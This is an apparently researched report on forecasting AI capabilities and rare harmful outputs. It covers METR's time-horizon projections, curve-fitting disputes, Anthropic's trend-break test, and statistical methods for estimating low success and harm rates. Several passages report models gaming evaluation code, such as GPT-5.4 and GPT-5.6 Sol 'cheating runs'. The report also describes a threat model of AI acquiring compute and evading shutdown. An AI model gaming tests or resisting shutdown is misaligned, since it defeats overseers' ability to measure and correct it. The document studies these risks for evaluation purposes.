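In November 2025 METR used a projection of this kind to judge whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months. The two dangers it considered were that AI systems might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or might become able to acquire computing resources, keep them and evade shutdown. METR needed a figure that OpenAI's progress was unlikely to exceed, so it projected the high end of the plausible range.

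METR began with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. It drew task families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It drew with replacement at every level, so a family could appear twice in one sample and not at all in the next. From each sample, METR calculated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years.

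Taking the newest model's horizon and the growth rate from the same sample matters because they tend to move together. A sample with many tasks that the newest model handles well raises both that model's estimated horizon and the slope of the line that ends at it. Drawing the two numbers independently would produce too few cases that combine a high start with fast growth, so the upper bound would be too low.

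METR then moved the starting date back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release. With a doubling time of four months, the extra 60 days of growth raise every projected horizon by about 41%.

Finally, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons at each future date. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. If the samples captured all the uncertainty, OpenAI's true horizon on that date would have had a 1 in 40 chance of being higher.

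Different starting horizons and growth rates can produce that figure. A horizon of 162 minutes in late September reaches 13 hours 25 minutes by mid-April if it doubles every 90 days. A horizon of 350 minutes, the top of METR's range for the model, gets there by doubling about every 172 days. The bound therefore allowed for either an underestimated starting horizon or unusually fast progress, but not for the extremes of both.

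METR said that there are many ways to do such an extrapolation, and that most of those that keep the trend intact stay below 20 hours. It used this rounder number in its argument about risk, with some support from OpenAI's confidential answers about its assumptions. Under that bound, models would probably still fail more than half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so agents would still often fail day-long tasks. In its experience, agents also do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. METR therefore concluded that OpenAI's on-trend models were unlikely to pose either danger within six months.

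The starting point was open to dispute because METR had counted cheating runs as failures and kept seven tasks that it considered faulty. Reversing both choices raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 15 minutes. With the same growth, the April bound would then have been about 26 hours instead of 13. METR had a good reason to reject the cheating runs, which it had reviewed by hand, but removing the faulty tasks alone raised the horizon by about 28%.

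The whole projection also assumed that the trend would not break. METR said it could not rule out an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute, either of which could make the past growth rate a poor predictor. It had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so it had little experience of how often they fail.

This condition makes the claim harder to refute. If OpenAI had produced a model with a 40-hour horizon in March, people could have disagreed about whether the forecast was wrong or the trend had broken and the forecast no longer applied. METR's earlier report on GPT-5 had a worse version of this problem. It covered only "incremental" development, defined as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, so a bigger gain could never count against it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR switched to a fixed period of six months to avoid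 this circularity. An exact threshold for a large increase in compute would have removed more of it.

### The measurements that followed

The bound is not directly comparable with later results, because METR made the projection with its old test suite but measured the later models with the larger one from January 2026. Switching suites raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If the bound would rise by similar proportions, 13 hours 25 minutes on the old suite corresponds to roughly 15 to 21 hours on the new one. The table uses the original figures.

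| Model | Developer | METR listed it | 50% horizon | Under 13 h 25 min? | Under 20 h? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 20 February | about 12 h | Central estimate only | Central estimate only |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10 April | about 5.7 h (about 13 h if cheating counts) | Yes, by either rule | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | 8 May | at least 16 h | No | Unknown |

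METR's forecast was about OpenAI, so GPT-5.4 is the relevant test. METR's update log confirms when it added the model, but both time horizons given here come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item labeled "AI-generated". The standard horizon is 5.7 hours, well under half the forecast's bound. It is about twice the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and doubling in less than five months looks like ordinary growth at the recent rate. If cheating runs count as successes, the horizon is within half an hour of the bound but still below it.

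GPT-5.4 is therefore consistent with the forecast but can't fully confirm it. METR added the 60 days because it was trying to bound what OpenAI might reach, including with unreleased models. A public model above the bound would have contradicted the forecast. GPT-5.4 fell below it, but OpenAI could have had an unreleased model above it at the time.

The next OpenAI model with a METR result, GPT-5.6 Sol, came in late June, about five weeks after the six months ended. Its result would have been inconclusive even if it had come in time, because its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating runs. The first figure is below both bounds, and the other two are far above them.

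The two Anthropic models are relevant to the wider claim that no developer would pass 20 hours in that period. Some sentences in METR's report refer to AI systems in general, but METR took the starting horizon and growth rate from OpenAI's models alone, and its conclusion about risk mentions only OpenAI. The calculation did not account for another company being ahead or improving faster.

If a reader had nonetheless applied the bound to the whole industry, it would have looked doubtful by February. Projecting the bound back from April to the release of Opus 4.6, at the growth rates above, gives about 8 to 10 hours, and Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. However, the 95% interval for that measurement, 5 to 66 hours, is too wide to show that the model exceeded the bound, and the change of suite could account for the difference.

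Mythos Preview is stronger evidence against the wider claim. Its result of at least 16 hours is above 13 hours 25 minutes, though not clearly above the range of 15 to 21 hours that allows for the new suite. METR's measurement gives only a lower limit, so we can't tell from it whether the model passed 20 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Barry's predictions of 34 to 40 hours for the launch version would put it well above 20, but they are based on Anthropic's index rather than a METR test of that version.

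METR had anticipated this difficulty. In the November report, it constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best result of any real agent on each task. Even this agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours on the old suite, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. A bound is of little use if the test can't detect when a model exceeds it, and a six-month forecast of a fast-growing quantity can easily extend past the longest tasks available at the time of the forecast.

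### Exponential, accelerating and levelling curves

The projections so far assume a constant doubling time. Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, or they could begin to level off. Two or three years of data are usually not enough to distinguish these three patterns.

An invented example shows why. All three curves below fit the same two years of measurements, to within the precision of the data.

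| Curve | Two years ago | One year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 18 min | 1.8 h | 20 h | 400 h | 15,000 h |
| Exponential | 15 min | 2.0 h | 16 h | 128 h | 1,024 h |
| Levelling | 12 min | 2.2 h | 13 h | 41 h | 69 h |

On the dates with data, the accelerating and levelling curves stay within 25% of the exponential one. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, so the measurements aren't precise enough to show which curve is right. Two years later, the accelerating curve is more than 200 times as high as the levelling one. The difference is much smaller over short periods. Six months from now, the accelerating curve gives about 82 hours, the exponential curve about 45 and the levelling curve about 25.

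*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows the same thing with the real data. The analysis refitted METR's results up to GPT-5.2 with item response theory, using four different curves for the models' ability over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve means accelerating growth, a saturating curve means a ceiling, and a power law can bend either way.

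All four fitted the past about equally well, and they predicted results left out of the fit with accuracy too similar to favor any one of them. But they gave quite different dates for when models would reach a 50% horizon of one month or of 125 years. The post connects the 125-year horizon with forecasts of automated coding.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
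|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

These intervals are too narrow, as the post acknowledges, because they treat the human completion times as exact. Each interval also assumes that its row's curve is correct. The straight line alone gives an uncertainty of about 14 months for the one-month horizon, but choosing a different curve can move the central date by ten months or give no date at all.

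The analysis found weak evidence against slower-than-exponential growth, since the fitted power law bent upwards. It also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that the other curves would fit poorly if the analysis went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. The author then added the older models, and the curves still fit about equally well. The longer series also has a visible kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well. Early data can rule out a curve only if the same process produced the early and the recent progress, and the kink is a reason to doubt that.

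METR uses an exponential curve, which fitted the data on models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The exponential is therefore a sensible default for the next few months, but being unable to estimate a ceiling is not evidence that it is far away.

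The curves differ most at the top of the range, so new measurements there would separate them fastest, but the January suite is also least reliable there. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues more broadly that the trend is visible over several years but lost in the noise over shorter periods. Its example is that the confidence intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

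Overlapping intervals exaggerate this problem somewhat. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and all models take the same tasks. A different selection that lowered one model's horizon would probably have lowered the others' too. METR points out that errors in its measurements are highly correlated for this reason. The ranking of two models is therefore more reliable than the estimate of either one's horizon, but a curve's shape also depends on the size of each gain.

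The re-analysis raises a separate dispute about 80% horizons, which illustrates how an error in level affects a date. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's average success rate. The post's estimate of the latest model's 80% horizon, which allows for this variation, is about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Barry had built a similar model that gave about twice METR's figure. He suspects that the post's analysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real variation in difficulty.

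In the post's model, allowing for variation in difficulty cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of about 20. Even an error in level this large is only about four doublings, which limits how far it moves the forecast date. Under exponential growth, it delays a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. Under the quadratic curve, the delay is only 11 months, because growth is faster by then.

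### Trends on other tasks

A growth rate measured on METR's software tasks may not hold on other kinds of tasks. AISI tracks horizons on its own hacking tasks and first estimated that they doubled every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend. A horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Anyone who planned defences a year ahead from the first estimate would have prepared for less than half the capability that the revised trend implied.

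Both corrections went in the same direction, as we would expect if progress sped up while AISI was measuring it. A line fitted across a change of pace averages the old and new rates, so it lags behind the new rate until enough new models have come out. The 4.7-month figure was probably too slow even for the period it described, because of the token limit on AISI's runs.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that from June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen every month, and no fixed conversion between benchmark horizons and horizons on company work will stay accurate. Four months is a short period, but the data are direct evidence about the kind of task that matters for automating research. Forecasters interested in that work should therefore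 extrapolate from data on those tasks, where such data exist.

### Measuring a trend break

A result far above the trend line could be a measurement fluke, a one-off jump after which progress returns to its old pace, or the start of faster progress. These possibilities imply very different forecasts, and a single new point is consistent with all three.

Anthropic introduced a test for this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It starts from the company's internal version of the ECI. For each model, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration, and it keeps only models that set a new record among its own. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the slopes:

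slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

A ratio of 2 means that capability is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio came from the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The highest came from the break at Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

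The range is so wide because the ratio depends on how long a period the fit spreads the same jump over. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. If we attribute those extra points to the two months before release, they add almost 35 points a year to the slope, and the ratio is about 3.6. Spreading them over four months gives a ratio of 2.3, and over a full year, 1.4. A later breakpoint therefore gives a higher ratio, but with fewer models to support it.

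The score was uncertain too. Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them helped determine its score, and Anthropic considered the selection of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed, and refitted the index at each past release date with only the data available then. The refitting tested whether the method makes every new model look like a break from the trend when it first appears. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but did not know whether the new pace would continue.

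Claude Opus 4.7's score seemed to support the view that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the earlier trend line, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was more than five months ahead of that line. But Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and did not affect the slope ratio. It also revealed little about how Mythos Preview might help Anthropic's research, because it came only nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, too soon for any such effect to reach a new model.

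The evidence for a lasting change came months later. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. In November, METR's investigation inside Anthropic found an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but the internal models ruled this out. So for at least part of 2026, the data that could settle the question existed only inside Anthropic.

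METR's overall range for the acceleration was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would raise the ratio even if later progress were normal.

Any test of this kind detects a change in trend late, because scores take time to diverge from the old line by more than the measurement error. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, the rate doubles to 28, and each score is accurate to within about 3 points. After two months, a new model is 2.3 points above the old line, which is less than the measurement error. After six months, it is 7 points above. If every 5 points corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, anyone still using the old trend would by then underestimate the horizon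 by a factor of 2.6.

Anthropic describes the test mainly as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, since AI can't have sped up overall progress if progress hasn't sped up. This logic holds for the past, but a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that progress isn't accelerating now, because the pace could have doubled two months earlier without visibly changing the ratio. The slope at Mythos Preview's release also contains no information about the model's own contribution, because any acceleration that went into building it came from people and earlier models. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research, based on interviews with the staff involved. By October, METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

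Until results from later models show which slope is right, a forecaster can project both. At the old pace, doubling every four months, a 16-hour horizon would reach 45 hours after six months. If an acceleration of 1.9 times applied to horizons as well as to the index, the doubling time would fall to about 64 days and the projection would rise to about 115 hours.

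## Estimating success rates too low to observe

A forecast of what the best models can usually do doesn't show how often a model will succeed at one particularly hard task. If an evaluator runs a model on that task 100 times and the model fails every time, its success rate could still be 1%, which is too high to ignore for some dangerous tasks.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

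(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial has suffered a given side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. A hundred failures put the bound at 3%, and a thousand put it at 0.3%. With fewer than about 30 attempts, the evaluator needs the exact formula. METR usually makes six attempts at a task, and if all six fail, the exact formula puts the bound at 39%.

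To rule out a success rate of one in a million, the evaluator would need three million failures in a row, which is impractical when each attempt takes an agent hours. Even a low upper bound on the success rate may not reassure a developer whose model has many users, because at a rate of 0.3%, another thousand attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time.

The bound allows only for bad luck in sampling. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects before reading anything into a count of zero. AI evaluators have to ask the same about the scaffold and the token budget. (The same arithmetic can also bound how often a test misses an ability that is there.)

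An evaluator who can't afford more runs needs some assumption about how success comes about.

### Milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The first splits a task into milestones that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The evaluator estimates the chance of completing each milestone, given that the agent has completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the results:

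P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

In each trial of a later stage, the agent starts as if it had already finished the earlier stages. The starting point can be a solution that a person wrote or the state that another successful run reached.

Suppose a task has three stages, and an evaluator runs each one 100 times. The agent passes the first stage 20 times, the second 10 times and the third 25 times, so its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.5%. An agent with that success rate would have a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 full runs. The estimate from the stages has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and the evaluator would need roughly 1,200 full runs to match that precision. The 300 stage runs might take no more compute than 100 full runs, because each covers only part of the task.

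### Expert best-of-N

When an agent can't get past a milestone, the second method measures how much help it needs. At each step the model proposes N actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. If that is the i-th action, the method counts the expert's help as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits and multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

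For example, if an expert picks the first, second, first and third proposals over four steps, the expert has supplied about 8.2 bits of information. The estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 288.

The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on sum to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as prior probabilities for which proposal the expert will need. They don't come from measuring how often the model takes a useful step without help.

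### How both compared with full runs

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the two methods on ten tasks easy enough for the true success rates to be measured. The tasks involved running code, using a command line and solving logic and maths problems, and each had two to eight milestones. The researchers ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times on each full task and 100 times on each milestone. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task, with 16 proposals at each step. The table shows five of the ten tasks. A full run counts as a success if its final answer was correct.

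| Task | Full runs | Milestones | Top of milestone interval | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, then change it again based on its output | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 36% | 45% | 5.0% |
| Solve a chain of puzzles in text files | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

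The milestone estimate was below the measured success rate on all ten tasks. On seven of them, the measured rate was above the top of the method's 97.5% confidence interval. The expert estimates were far worse and showed little correlation with the true rates.

Most of the error in the milestone method comes from runs that reach the right answer in a way the milestones don't allow for. In one maths problem, for example, the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. When Højmark and colleagues counted a full run as successful only if it also submitted every milestone correctly and in order, nine of the ten tasks fell within the interval. They had picked tasks with a natural order, so the error is likely to be larger for tasks like debugging a big program, where an agent can fix the faults in almost any order.

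The remaining error comes from dependence between stages. Two runs can pass the same milestone but leave the agent in very different positions for the next stage, one with tidy code and the other with messy code that happens to work. On the first task in the table, only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor. In full runs, 1% passed both milestones. Starting the second stage from the seven poor solutions gave an estimate of 0.1%, ten times too low, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%, about four times too high.

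The formula for expert best-of-N is flawed. The method is a form of importance sampling, which means drawing from a process that produces the event more often and then giving each result a smaller weight to compensate. The correct weight is the probability of the result under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. If nearly every action the model proposes would make progress, the expert hardly helps and the weight should be close to 1, but the formula never gives a weight above 1/2.

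The error therefore grows with the number of steps, however easy they are. The doubling task has eight milestones, and eight factors of 1/2 give the table's estimate of 0.4%, although the model almost always solved the task. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can turn bits of help into a success rate, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can raise its bit count to that of a hard one. They also left out runs that failed even with the expert's help, and including those as zeros would have lowered the estimates further.

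The same team tried a variant in which the expert counts how many of ten proposals would make progress, then continues from the best one. The share of useful proposals replaces the factor 1/(i(i + 1)). On a task that the model solved 95% of the time, this gave an estimate of 70%, much closer than the 5.5% from expert best-of-N. The estimate for the freon task was still only 24%.

### What this means for an upper bound

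Anyone who wants to show that a model can't do something needs an estimate that errs high, but both of these methods usually err low. Using the top of the milestone interval doesn't fix this, because the interval accounts for chance variation in each stage but not for the routes that the milestones leave out. On the first task in the table, the top of the interval was 0.3%, a tenth of the true rate. That was the only one of the ten tasks on which success was rare, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large the error becomes when the success rate is one in a million.

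The estimates are more useful as evidence that a model can do something than as evidence that it can't. If a milestone-based estimate is 5%, the true rate is probably at least that high, provided the later stages didn't start from unusually good solutions.

A milestone can give an upper bound on an agent's success rate if the agent can't complete the task without reaching it. If the agent fails all 300 attempts at the milestone from realistic starting points, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 1% on its success rate at that milestone, and therefore on the whole task. This may take far fewer resources than 300 full runs. Few complex tasks have steps in such a fixed order, but one of the DeepMind tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, comes close, since the agent has to get the software before it can create the wallet, and create the wallet before it can generate an address.

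### Success over repeated attempts

Once a model has succeeded a few times, an evaluator may want to predict how often it would succeed at least once in k attempts. The obvious approach is to put the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates by simulation that the result is biased. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so random errors in the observed rate pull the answer down on average. The paper uses a standard alternative:

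1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For a model that succeeded once in ten attempts, the obvious formula gives a 41% chance of at least one success in five. The alternative gives 50%, because half of all possible groups of five drawn from the ten recorded attempts contain the successful one.

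*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives how much this estimate varies by chance, assuming that runs are independent and have the same success rate. An agent that keeps notes from earlier attempts would violate that assumption.

The alternative formula can't be used for more attempts than the evaluator recorded. To go further, the evaluator has to assume something about how success rates vary between tasks, and that assumption strongly affects the estimate. The table compares three invented sets of tasks where the model succeeds on 10% of first attempts.

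| Attempts per task | Every task has a 10% success rate | Rates vary widely (beta distribution) | A tenth of tasks always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 41% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% | 10% |

The middle column uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with more attempts. Averaged over all the tasks, it falls by only about a fifth for each tenfold increase in attempts, because the hardest tasks make up more and more of the failures. This slower decline is a power law, like the scaling laws for loss.

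The forecast for 1,000 attempts therefore depends mainly on tasks with very low success rates, where a small sample usually contains no successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution to the recorded successes and uses it to predict the result for more attempts. It also shows that an earlier fitting method, which sorted the observed rates into bins, consistently underestimated success rates.

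The same approach can estimate reliability. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions and gives a formula for the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts. In the middle column of the table, a model would succeed on ten out of ten attempts for 1.3% of tasks, compared with one in ten billion if every task had a 10% success rate.

### The worst case among many queries

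Users' queries vary just as tasks do, and a few may be far more likely than the rest to draw a harmful answer. A developer might test 1,000 queries, see no harmful answers, and release the model to people who send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use the test queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of those millions is to draw a harmful answer.

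A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour in question. This can be one in a million even if every response the evaluator has seen was harmless. The method extrapolates Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Among 100,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability should be around Q(100,000).

To extend Q(n) beyond the sample, they turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict things like the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, after converting each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). This leads to a power law:

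−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−r)

The constants c and r come from a straight-line fit to the ten highest scores in the sample. If we plot the logarithm of −ln Q(n) against the logarithm of n, the law is a straight line, which the forecaster extends to larger n.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, Q(100) is 10^(−8) and Q(1,000) is 10^(−6). The exponent's magnitude falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the power law it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 at 10,000 and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 responses. The fit is sensitive to chance variation in the sample. If Q(1,000) had been about three times higher, at 10^(−5.5), the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been six times higher.

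Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought hazardous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000.

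The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually good but sometimes very wrong. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel forecasts. Because the Gumbel forecasts can still be too low, a developer who wants an upper bound would have to add a margin. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

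For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

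The method assumes that future queries will resemble the sampled ones. They did in these experiments because the same prompt generated both sets, but they may not after release, when people who want harmful answers can change their approach when refused. The extrapolation also covered at most three orders of magnitude, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six.

### Measuring rare outputs with fewer samples

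A forecast of this kind needs an elicitation probability for every sampled query, and measuring a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many thousands of responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. The method alters the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and weights each harmful response by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the response's probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one.

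For example, suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, with an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. In 500 responses from the original model, the evaluator would probably have seen no harmful ones. The weights are calculated from the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to each response. Expert best-of-N has no such weights, because nobody can calculate the probability of a person's choice.

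On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues also found that checking a single response per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 responses per request.

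Harmless-looking changes of wording had an even larger effect. The researchers had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and some rewrites raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

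Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of the rewrites from the estimates for the other 30%. This was a fairly easy test, since a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both groups. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have. The experiments covered only single responses from models that don't reason before they answer.

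Højmark and colleagues suggested another approach, weighted ensemble sampling, for agents on hard tasks. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single responses. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies responses in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

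The estimate is unbiased with any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it vary widely. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping needed half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Random grouping needed more than five times as many, and 91% of its estimates were zero. On agent tasks, milestones could define the groups. A run that reached the goal by another route would still count, which would remove the main error in the milestone method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities, as the milestone method does, but defines the stages by rising score levels instead of fixed steps.

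*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest efficiency gain so far. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original, and then reweights the copy's responses to estimate the original's probability. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the compute used for training. On GPT-2, with 128 responses per estimate, the error for events rarer than one in ten million stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions, averaged across events. The tests used artificial events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and two models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

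Yang and colleagues warn that one can't tell from the weights of the sampled responses whether the altered model has missed other ways for the event to happen. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, but 90% of that probability comes from a kind of response that the altered model almost never produces. Nearly all repeated estimates would be close to one in ten million, so they would agree with each other but be ten times too low as an upper bound.

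## Replacing people and real settings with simulations

The methods so far take the test as given and work out what its results imply. But many tests replace part of the real situation with something artificial, and repeating such a test won't reveal whether the replacement changed the result. To find out how well an agent serves customers, for example, an evaluator may have a language model play the customer. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, the evaluator may build an artificial one. (Analysts also simulate data with known answers to check their statistical methods, which is a separate use.)

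A simulated customer has to reproduce whatever real customers do that affects the agent's success, such as forgetting an order number or losing patience. If it also rates the agent, its ratings have to match those of real customers. A simulated computer network has to contain the obstacles and openings that decide whether a real attack succeeds. Even a realistic test of a model working alone doesn't measure what people can achieve with its help, because they may not ask the right questions or be able to use the answers. Only trials with people can measure that.

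### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer from written instructions, and a program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the tasks, the agent (GPT-5.2) and the checking program, and changed only the customer. They compared 31 language models with 451 people recruited online in the United States, on the same 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

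The simulated customers were more polite and more uniform than the real ones, and they volunteered more information early on. The table shows how often some kinds of message came up.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
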